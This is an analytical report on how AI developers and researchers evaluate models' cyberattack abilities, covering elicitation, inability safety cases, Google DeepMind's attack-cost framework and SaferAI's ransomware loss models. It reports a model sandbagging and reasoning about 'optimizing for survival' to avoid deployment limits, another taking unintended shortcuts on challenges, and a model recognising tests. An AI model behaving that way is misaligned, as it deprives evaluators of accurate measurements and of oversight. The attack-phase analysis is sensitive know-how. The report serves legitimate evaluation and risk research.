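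Other parts of OpenAI's testing were probably harder than a real attack. One benchmark, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in open-source web applications, but OpenAI didn't give the model their source code, which an attacker could often download. In one cyber range scenario, earlier models succeeded only after testers told them the memory addresses they needed. OpenAI recorded the unaided attempts as failures, but a skilled attacker might be able to supply that information and leave the rest to the model.

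Testers also have to draw out as much of the model's ability as an attacker could, which is called elicitation. The effort this takes depends on the attacker. An analyst with $1,000 probably won't do much to improve a model, but an intelligence agency might train it on a private collection of software flaws that no evaluator has seen. Developers can keep records showing that they kept improving the prompts, tools and training until further work made little difference, and they can let outsiders read the transcripts.

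Experienced testers can still greatly underestimate a model's ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that experimental software around the model more than doubled its performance on one AI research test. The security company Irregular ran simulated network attacks for OpenAI, in which GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time and the older GPT-5.2-thinking 100%. Irregular used different software to run the two models, so the newer model's lower score may reflect the setup more than its ability.

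The number of attempts is another part of elicitation. Google gave its model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts, but an 87% chance within 200. An evaluator who stopped at 10 would usually miss an ability that a patient attacker could use.

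Some developers correct for other causes of low scores. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4.6 without safety training and used the best score from any version in its overall assessment. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. By February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert behaviour overall, and the sandbagging finding didn't concern hacking exercises,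 but evaluators can no longer treat sandbagging as only hypothetical.

Counting refusals as successes doesn't solve this problem, because a deliberate wrong answer can look like a real mistake. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on examples of successful solutions, which should make it harder for the model to hide an ability it already has. This can fail if the examples are poor, or if the model can't learn the method they use but could solve the task another way. Developers can also check whether a score is surprisingly low compared with the scores of smaller models in the same family, though that won't help if abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models get larger.

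The result also has to remain true after release, when attackers may have better tools or train the model further. Evaluators can allow for this with a safety margin. If they expect better tools to add 15 percentage points to a score over the next year, they can treat any model within 15 points of the threshold as having already reached it. They can also follow public leaderboards to see how much new techniques improve similar models, though attackers have little reason to publish their own.

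A developer that runs a model on its own servers can test it again and withdraw it if necessary. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn after release, because other people already have copies. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it for hacking to see how capable it could become, but could only cover the training methods that its researchers knew about and had the resources to try.

### Where developers stopped making the argument

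The claim about the data analyst would now be hard to defend for a leading model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Companies still make inability arguments, but about thresholds set at much more serious abilities.

Google made an inability safety case for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an older set, up from 6 for the previous generation. This put it above a warning level, but Google concluded that it had not reached the company's threshold for severe harm from cyberattacks. The main evidence was that the model could not finish any of the 13 challenges in a newer set, each of which simulated a complete attack. Google reached the same conclusion for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini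 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's documentation.

A score of 0 out of 13 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a model that could solve one in ten such challenges would still fail all 13 about a quarter of the time. The challenges also required the model to complete every stage itself, whereas Google's threshold concerns how much the model helps attackers. A model could complete three stages out of four, save an experienced criminal group weeks of work, and still score zero. Google called the results preliminary and gave no figures for partial progress, so its claim is harder to assess.

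OpenAI based its inability argument on past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. It found that each attack had required advanced exploits, automation of the whole attack, and consistent performance. It then matched a test to each requirement, so that a model falling short on any one test could count as below the company's "High" level, subject to review by its leadership. This makes inability fairly easy to argue. However, these are the requirements for a whole operation, and human attackers could meet some of them themselves.

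In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High but expected its models to do so soon. It repeated both statements for GPT-5.2-Codex, which it judged not consistent enough. With GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI for the first time no longer argued that a model fell below High. The model passed all three tests, so the company treated it as High without definitive evidence that it was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the stronger claim that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

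The published scores don't show a sharp change in consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance. The cyber range results changed more, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. If the CVE-Bench score decided the case that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the ability, that case was already fragile.

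Much like Google's model, which scored 0 out of 13, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios run by Irregular. OpenAI could have used this result to argue that the model fell short of its High threshold, but it still concluded that it couldn't rule out High. Google also says that it will take precautions when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. The two companies used different tests and thresholds, so their conclusions don't necessarily contradict each other, but Google gave more weight to a failure on complete attacks.

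After GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could still argue that its models fell below the next level, "Critical", which includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI assessed models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, stated that the model did reach Critical. The argument that OpenAI's models were below Critical had lasted about six months longer than the argument that they were below High.

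Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, makes inability claims about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about automating AI research. Even in these areas, the company says it is becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the model has reached its thresholds, partly because the model does so well on the tests meant to rule this out.

A developer that can no longer claim its model lacks dangerous cyber abilities may still be able to claim that the model has weaker ones than another model. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 cannot chain many exploits together as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 can, partly because Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Such a comparison can support a claim of low marginal risk only if attackers can already use the stronger model. Otherwise, the weaker model may be the best tool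 available to them.

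## Google DeepMind's attack-chain analysis: choosing which abilities to test

Google's case that Gemini 3 Pro lacked dangerous cyber abilities rested on two sets of hacking challenges, so the choice of challenges matters. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google chose them. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, started from records of real attacks, identified the phases that required the most resources from attackers, and wrote tests for those phases.

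Google DeepMind's researchers were dissatisfied with existing tests because defenders couldn't use the scores to decide what to do. For example, if a model is very good at working out what a compiled program does, a hospital's security team can't tell from that whether to buy new software, retrain its staff or ignore the result.

### From 12,000 attempts to seven kinds of attack

The records include more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The underlying data covers the use of Gemini by known hacking groups, many linked to governments, from more than 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues sort examples by the seven phases of the cyber kill chain. In the scouting phase, attackers asked about published software flaws and the staff of target organisations. Later in an attack, they asked for more persuasive fraudulent emails, help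 with malicious scripts, or a way to pick out sensitive documents from a large collection.

Besides these records, the researchers consulted security experts, reports from security companies, and a database of major incidents kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They then chose a short list of attacks, without using a formula, by looking for ones that are common, do serious damage, and seem likely to benefit from AI. The 12,000 attempts mainly informed their view of which uses of AI were likely.

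The paper refers to seven resulting types, or archetypes, although its main list has only six:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about

The paper gives no scores for the candidates, so another team with the same records might well have chosen differently. The types also overlap. Phishing is a way into a network, malware is something to run there, and a zero-day is a kind of flaw, so one ransomware attack could involve all three. The overlap does little harm if the list is only a reminder of what to test (SaferAI later reused the categories in its own risk models), but if someone adds up AI's effects on each type, the same improvement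 could be counted three times.

### Why cost matters

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could sharply reduce the cost of steps that were once too expensive for most attackers. Finding a zero-day flaw, for instance, can take specialists months. If AI did most of that work, many more people could afford the attack.

For each phase of an attack, the researchers therefore consider how much time, labour and specialist knowledge it normally takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They call a phase a bottleneck if it is a serious obstacle to the attacker, and prioritise bottlenecks where AI might sharply reduce the time, labour or knowledge required. In the earlier ransomware example, "bottleneck" instead meant the step whose failure most reduced the number of successful attacks. The same step is often a bottleneck in both senses,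 since attackers can usually improve their chances by spending more time.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that an attack costs a gang $200,000 in labour. Choosing and researching the victim costs $10,000, writing malware that escapes detection costs $120,000, and everything else costs $70,000. If *s* is a phase's share of the total cost and *r* is the fraction of that phase's cost that AI removes, then:

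**fraction of total cost saved = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃**

An AI system that does all the victim research for free saves the gang only 5% of the attack's cost, while one that halves the cost of the malware saves 30%. Evaluators therefore learn more by testing how much AI helps with the malware.

The researchers compare their approach to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a representative basket of goods, and evaluators could track the cost of a representative basket of attacks as AI improves. The paper proposes averaging the savings, perhaps with more weight on common or damaging attacks, into a single "cost differential score" for each model. It presents a heat map of possible savings by phase but doesn't report a score for the model it tested.

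### Malware, from attack type to test score

Malware qualified for the list because it is widespread and has caused great damage. The paper's precedents include the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the Black Basta ransomware group. The bottlenecks are writing the malware, getting it onto the victim's machines, keeping it there after a restart, communicating with it covertly, and avoiding detection throughout. AI might help attackers avoid detection by producing many variants of the malware or by making its behaviour look normal.

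To test this, the evaluators asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to encrypt a large file system, as ransomware does, without alerting software that watched for suspicious processes. The model succeeded in 44% of its attempts at the easy version, in which it could see how the detection worked, and 10% at the medium version, in which it couldn't.

Converting those percentages into a cost saving requires information the paper doesn't provide. Suppose a programmer would charge $1,000 for the same work, each attempt by the model costs $5, and anyone can see at once whether it worked. The average cost of a success is about $11 at a 44% success rate and $50 at 10%. The attacker saves at least 95% either way, so the difference hardly matters. But if the attempts take place inside the victim's network and a failure sets off an alarm, even 44% may be too low to be useful.

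The researchers planned to compare how long a task takes with and without AI, and to measure how easily the model could repeat it on other targets. But the published results are success rates, with no human times for comparison. Readers therefore have to infer the change in cost, which the method is supposed to measure.

### How Gemini 2.0 Flash did

Rodriguez and colleagues developed 50 challenges with outside organisations. They avoided public exercises because their solutions might be in a model's training data. Two challenges only tested whether the model could follow simple instructions. Of the rest, eight were easy enough that a practitioner with limited experience should solve them, 28 were medium, and 12 were hard enough to be challenging for experienced practitioners.

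The researchers gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash the software it needed to run commands and see the results, and allowed it up to 30 commands per attempt. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%). By the paper's main count, it solved 12 challenges at least once: both of the simplest, six easy, four medium and none of the hard ones.

The paper is inconsistent about this. A separate list of successes includes only four easy challenges and a hard one that the model solved in 10% of attempts. The model was weak by either count, but it is unclear whether later progress on the hard challenges started from zero solved or one.

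The success rates by type of skill were as follows. The phases are those where each skill matters most.

| Skill | Main phase of attack | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security, such as avoiding detection | Installing and controlling a foothold | 40% |
| Malware development | Preparing the malicious software | 30% |
| Information gathering | Scouting the target | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Exploiting a flaw | 6% |

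Many failures were simple mistakes, such as using a command-line option that doesn't exist. Longer tasks gave the model more chances to make such mistakes. The model also tended to fall back on generic strategies or to try slight variations of an approach that wasn't working.

The researchers concluded that the model couldn't carry out a complete attack or give significant help with a high-impact one. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) wrote in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a shorter account for the company's website, that current models were unlikely, in isolation, to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". But the paper says that AI was letting attackers work faster and at a larger scale, which can increase harm even without new abilities.

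They also concluded that other evaluators were neglecting evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access to a system). This is a fair point about which tests exist, but the 40% figure is weaker evidence that models are especially good at evasion. Apart from the two simplest challenges, the list of successes has nine entries, and six of them are versions of two tasks, searching or encrypting a file system without being noticed. The researchers partly attribute the high score to such tasks not usually requiring a long series of exactly correct commands, so the model may have been better at short tasks rather than at evasion.

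### From past attempts and cost savings to future harm

Records of misuse show what attackers found worth trying with the models they had. If hardly anyone asked Gemini to find new flaws in software, that may only mean it was bad at finding them. The records also can't include attackers Google failed to identify, or those who ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

The researchers anticipate part of this problem. They say the basket of attacks needs continual updating and should reflect expected trends as well as past incidents. They also used records of attacks carried out without AI, which show where human attackers struggle. These records seem more useful for choosing tests than the misuse data, since a step that takes experts months is worth testing even if nobody has yet asked a chatbot for help. Updating the basket is a weaker answer, because new misuse has to happen before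 anyone can record it.

Estimating the number of attacks from a cost saving is harder. Suppose the gang in the invented case spends $2 million a year on ten attacks. If AI cuts the cost of each from $200,000 to $140,000, the same budget pays for about 14. But if the gang can launder only ten ransoms a year, it will keep the savings and attack no more often. Cheaper attacks could also bring in new gangs, although this may take a very large saving. For example, the cost of an OC3 operation on RAND's scale would have to fall by 99% to fit an OC2 budget. A 30% saving might therefore make no difference to many would-be attackers, though a slightly larger saving on top of many earlier ones might suddenly make a large difference.

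Estimating damage is a further step, because two attacks that cost the same to carry out can do very different amounts of harm.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that a change in the cost of an attack could affect how often it happens, but they don't offer a way to calculate the effect. They mainly wanted to help defenders decide which phases to protect first, and a rough ranking may be enough for that. They also suggest using the results to imitate AI-assisted attackers in security exercises, and judging a defence by how much of the attacker's cost it restores. A company deciding whether to release a model needs more than a ranking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises analysts to state their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and about the abilities of different attackers.

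### Later Gemini models

Google soon began using the method for release decisions. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and Google estimated how much of the phase AI might automate. These estimates fill in some of the cost information missing from the original results, but Google didn't publish them in its report. One or two experts per case are also too few to show how much experts disagree.

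Scores on the 12 hard challenges rose quickly, from zero in the 2025 paper's main count to six for the Gemini 2.5 models and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google warns against a strict comparison because the conditions changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100, which could account for some of the rise from zero to six.

They can't account for the second, since Gemini 3 Pro had only 75 attempts. But it had longer runs and more tools, including web search, which may have helped. It found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 challenges. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved.

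The old set was nearly used up, so Google turned to the 13 simulated attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete. Unlike the original 50 challenges, these cover all seven attack types. But counting only completed attacks is an odd choice for a method based on attackers' costs, because AI could make one expensive phase much cheaper without completing the others.

Reports on the next models gave fewer numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's official summary, describes stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro's, but still below the company's critical level for severe harm. It also extends the cost argument to the cost of running the AI. In Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power to work on a problem, the model did considerably worse once the evaluators counted the cost of that computing. This cost matters more to a gang on a budget than to an intelligence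 agency. Even with a lot of computing, Deep Think showed no sign of greater ability than the ordinary mode.

In May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reported that further cyber testing had also found that model to be below the critical level. Neither document gives challenge scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came to that level.

Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon in a 217-page safety report in October 2026. The commentator thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various capability thresholds. He complains that many scores came without enough context to interpret them. He also notes that Argon recognised tests as tests much more often than earlier models, which makes sandbagging harder to rule out.

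Argon's work outside the challenges suggests how much had changed. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that the model can find, confirm and fix critical flaws without human help. It found one that earlier leading models had missed, in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google gave vetted defenders access first while it strengthened safeguards for a wider release.

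In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored lowest at exploiting flaws and highest at evasion. Those scores were a misleading guide to where AI would next help attackers. The cost analysis was a better guide, because it had identified the discovery of unknown flaws as a bottleneck, since this work takes experts so long.

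## Nine cyber risk models that turn benchmark scores into annual losses

Google DeepMind's cost analysis can show which parts of an attack AI makes cheaper, but not how much damage would follow. The research group SaferAI has tried to estimate that damage in dollars per year, starting from scores on hacking benchmarks. It took its approach from nuclear power, where engineers began calculating the chances of an accident half a century ago.

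American regulators once argued that even the worst reactor accident would have practically no consequences, because physical barriers would stop any release of radioactive material. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but very unlikely, so they needed probabilities. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate them.

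The basic calculation multiplies how often a part breaks by the chance that its backup fails. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that the emergency pumps fail one time in 100 when operators need them. The reactor then loses its cooling about once in 100,000 years. In a real study, analysts have to follow many such chains and find a failure rate for every part.

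WASH-1400 drew heavy criticism, and the Commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But the study had concluded that most of the risk came from apparently minor faults rather than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on. Faults of this minor kind led to the accident at the Three Mile Island plant that same year. The Commission later set a limit on how often a reactor's core could be damaged, at less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

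Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed the techniques that engineers use for such studies and argued that AI developers also need both a causal account of how a hazard leads to harm and an estimate of how likely and how severe each route is. Engineers can test a thousand pumps to learn how often they fail. Cybercrime is harder to study in at least one respect, because attackers seldom publish their failures and look for another way in after someone fixes a weakness.

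### A pilot with one step of one attack

SaferAI first tried the idea in early 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes a scenario in which a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of succeeding at this step without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours on these tasks. For each task, the researchers asked how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest one its AI could solve.

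The estimates rose to 30–35% for the AI models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else changed, an increase from 25% to 35% would mean 40% more successful attacks, and an increase from 25% to 65% would mean 2.6 times as many.

These figures come from very few people. SaferAI invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. It left out two people's answers after learning that they had misread the question. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, including discussion. The pilot didn't cover the number of attacks or the damage they do, so it couldn't be used to estimate losses.

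### Choosing the attacks

SaferAI published a complete method in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick measurable indicators of AI ability, ask experts how the risk changes with those indicators, and combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine cyberattacks.

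A scenario combines an actor, a target and a vector (a type of attack). The researchers used RAND's OC levels for actors and official lists of critical industries for targets, and they began with Google DeepMind's attack types for vectors. That gave 560 possible combinations, which they narrowed down with advice from four cybersecurity experts.

| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the account details on an invoice |
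| OC2 | Organisations with a lot of private data | Using bought passwords to steal data and demand money |
| OC2 | Small and medium companies | Stealing passwords and selling them to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Knocking services offline |
| OC3 | Small and medium companies | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
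| OC4 | Electricity company serving several states | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Weapons and aerospace manufacturer | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The researchers made the two ransomware scenarios one pair and the two sabotage scenarios another, to see whether AI lets the same attackers move on to bigger targets.

SaferAI favoured attacks that are common in the historical record and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking power stations. It also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios therefore partly reflects how SaferAI chose them.

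### Breaking an attack into steps

The ransomware scenario for small companies is the only one of the nine that human experts estimated with AI, and its numbers are public. A gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's files, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom to unlock them and keep the copies private.

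The losses come from the same four-part product as in the first section's ransomware example. To work out the chance of success, Murray and colleagues kept only those of the 14 MITRE ATT&CK tactics whose failure would end the attack. They left out persistence because a fast gang can finish without it, and defence evasion because a gang that gets caught already counts as failing at some other step.

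If every remaining step is necessary, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

**P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …**

Here *s*₁ means that the first step succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given that". The third term is the chance of completing step three for a gang that has already completed step two. Such a gang must also have completed step one, so an expert needs to consider only the previous step.

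Some steps contain several techniques, which can combine in three ways. Suppose technique A works 50% of the time and technique B works 40% of the time, independently of A.

| Type | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | P(A) × P(B) | 20% |
| OR | The attacker can try both and needs one | P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) | 70% |
| CHOICE | The attacker can try only one | *w*P(A) + (1 − *w*)P(B) | 45% if *w* is one half |

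In the last row, *w* is the share of attackers who pick A. SaferAI gives no formula for CHOICE, but this weighted average follows from its definition. The OR formula depends most on the assumption of independence. If the same careful administrator blocks both techniques, an attacker's second try adds little, and the true figure is closer to 50% than to 70%.

SaferAI stores each scenario as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which every box holds an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one box to another means that the second depends on the first. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of one term per box:

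**P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)**

The "parents" of a box are the boxes with arrows pointing to it. AI benchmark scores sit at the top of the diagram, with arrows to the number of gangs, the steps of the attack and the damage. A user can therefore enter a new score and recalculate the losses without consulting the experts again.

### The baseline for the ransomware gangs

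To count the gangs, the researchers started with an estimated 700 affiliates, which are groups or individuals who carry out attacks using ransomware developed by others. They assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs at the OC3 level. They also assumed that 40% of those gangs target companies of this size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt files, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

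They estimated attempts per gang in three ways, getting 150 a year from a gang's available working time, 350 from the historical number of successes, and 400 from the income that would keep a gang motivated. They settled on 200. They based the second and third figures on a success rate of about 10%, but the rate in the finished baseline is 6.4%. At that rate the two figures would be roughly 550 and 625, both above the plausible range of 75 to 500.

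The 6.4% is the product of the estimated chances of success at nine steps. The bottleneck is getting malicious code to run, which has the lowest chance, at 50%. A gang that never failed at this step would do twice as much damage. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay a ransom of about $550,000.

**10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

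Some of these inputs are weak. The $550,000, for instance, comes from a reported payment of $106,000 for companies of this size, which the researchers took to be a median and scaled up by the ratio of mean to median in an earlier survey. They checked the results against outside figures. Their estimates imply ransom income of about $2.1 million per gang, and extending this to all affiliates gives roughly $600 million a year. That is fairly close to the $813 million in ransom payments that analysts recorded worldwide for 2024, but the comparison doesn't test recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the estimated loss.

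One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but a reviewer who starts from finished numbers may still accept subtler errors.

In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark tasks, so SaferAI's uplift figures measure the effect of AI as a whole. A company deciding whether to release one more model would instead have to compare two points on the mapping.

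### From a benchmark score to a question for experts

A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that analysts use to estimate something they can't measure directly. SaferAI considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks as possible indicators. It wanted realistic tasks that researchers already trusted, that it could rank by difficulty, and that current models hadn't mastered. It chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a collection of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

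The researchers then matched each part of the attack to one benchmark. They used BountyBench for the number of gangs, their attempts and the early steps, and Cybench for later steps such as encrypting files. They also used Cybench for the size of the ransom, reasoning that a model's skill with cryptography is some indication of how well the gang would lock the files. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

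The experts' questions are about the hardest task an AI can solve, so the researchers have to convert a benchmark score into a task. Cybench makes this fairly easy, because its creators recorded how long the fastest human team took on each exercise. BountyBench has no such times, so an AI model ranked its 47 flaws by difficulty in four ways and the researchers merged the rankings.

The best BountyBench agent the researchers knew of had found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and no others. The agent had actually missed 12 of those 14 and found three much harder ones. An attacker may care more about the hard ones, since a single serious flaw can be enough to get in.

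### What the experts said

SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them in private. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. SaferAI intended the discussion between the two rounds to bring out the experts' reasons and clear up misunderstandings, not to produce a consensus.

The methodology paper gives an example question. If a certain task is the hardest coding task an AI can solve, how likely is it that a crime group with full access to that AI could develop a particular type of malware? Murray and colleagues define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. They also encourage experts to consider what else such an AI could probably do. For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those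 two values. The ransomware scenario had ten uncertain factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert answered 50 questions per round.

Much of the experts' disagreement was about things other than hacking. Some argued that AI would bring in few new gangs, because the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit group, for example, asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, though a gang without a reputation may struggle to frighten its victims into paying. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is very good at code would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

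Estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, varied much more than estimates of probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also spread further apart as the tasks got harder. Some answers suggested carelessness or confusion. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to one of the factors. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of that expert's range was anywhere from 0.08 to 0.8, although people who disagree with the rest of a group should presumably be less sure of themselves.

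The study of this scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the experts. It gave the model descriptions of five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and collected one round of estimates from each. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI collected estimates from both human experts and AI estimators. The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The AI estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the model multiplies its factors together, if two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is only 9% of what it should be. This helps explain why the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten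 times as large as the AI estimates.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The agreement on probabilities is also less impressive than it looks, because both groups started from the same baselines. Several of these were already 60% or more, which left limited room to disagree.

### Combining the answers

An expert's best guess and range have to become a curve that shows how likely each value is. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1:

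**density at x ∝ x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1), with mean α / (α + β)**

The two numbers α and β set the curve's shape. With α = 6 and β = 4, the mean is 60% and the curve is wide. With 60 and 40, the mean is still 60%, but the curve is much narrower, as it would be for a more confident expert.

For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a stretched beta distribution with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*:

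**mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

The baseline loss estimate depends on the shape of the whole curve. If 1 and 40 were hard limits on the number of gangs, with 10 as the most likely value, the mean would be 13.5. Also treating the ranges for attempts and damage this way, while leaving the success rate at 6.4%, would raise expected losses from $102 million to about $180 million.

The last step is Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get one possible annual loss. Repeating this many times (100,000 in the published table) produces a distribution of possible losses. Using one expert at a time keeps each person's answers together. Averaging each factor across the experts before multiplying could give the wrong total, as averaging skilled groups with beginners did in the first section's example.

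The table compares the most likely value of each factor without AI, with the best AI of autumn 2025, and with AI that has mastered both benchmarks. The last two columns come from the AI estimators, so the human experts would probably have given higher estimates for the quantities.

| Factor | Benchmark | Baseline | 2025 AI | Benchmarks mastered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | BountyBench | 10 | 12 | 18 |
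| Attempts per gang | BountyBench | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between machines | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps combined | None | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| Victim pays | Cybench | 30% | 34% | 30% |
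| Ransom, if paid | Cybench | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

SaferAI didn't ask for new estimates of the four combined steps, because each already had a baseline of at least 85%. The small changes in that row come from fitting and sampling the curves, not from any judgement about AI.

The appendix gives $103 million as the most likely total loss with 2025 AI, compared with a baseline of $102 million. The small gap does not show that AI made no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline comes from simple multiplication, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, which can be far below the average.

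Multiplying the most likely values in every column gives a rough comparison. The success rate rises from 6.4% to 11% with 2025 AI and to 14% once AI has mastered the benchmarks. Annual losses rise from about $100 million to $260 million and then to $590 million. Because of the problem with multiplying most likely values, the ratios between these totals are more useful than the amounts. The losses are also very uncertain. SaferAI's 90% range with 2025 AI runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

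### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI than without it. The largest relative increase was for the amateur phisher. The AI estimators thought AI would help this attacker most with researching victims and writing personalized emails. The estimates were higher still for AI that had mastered the benchmarks. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

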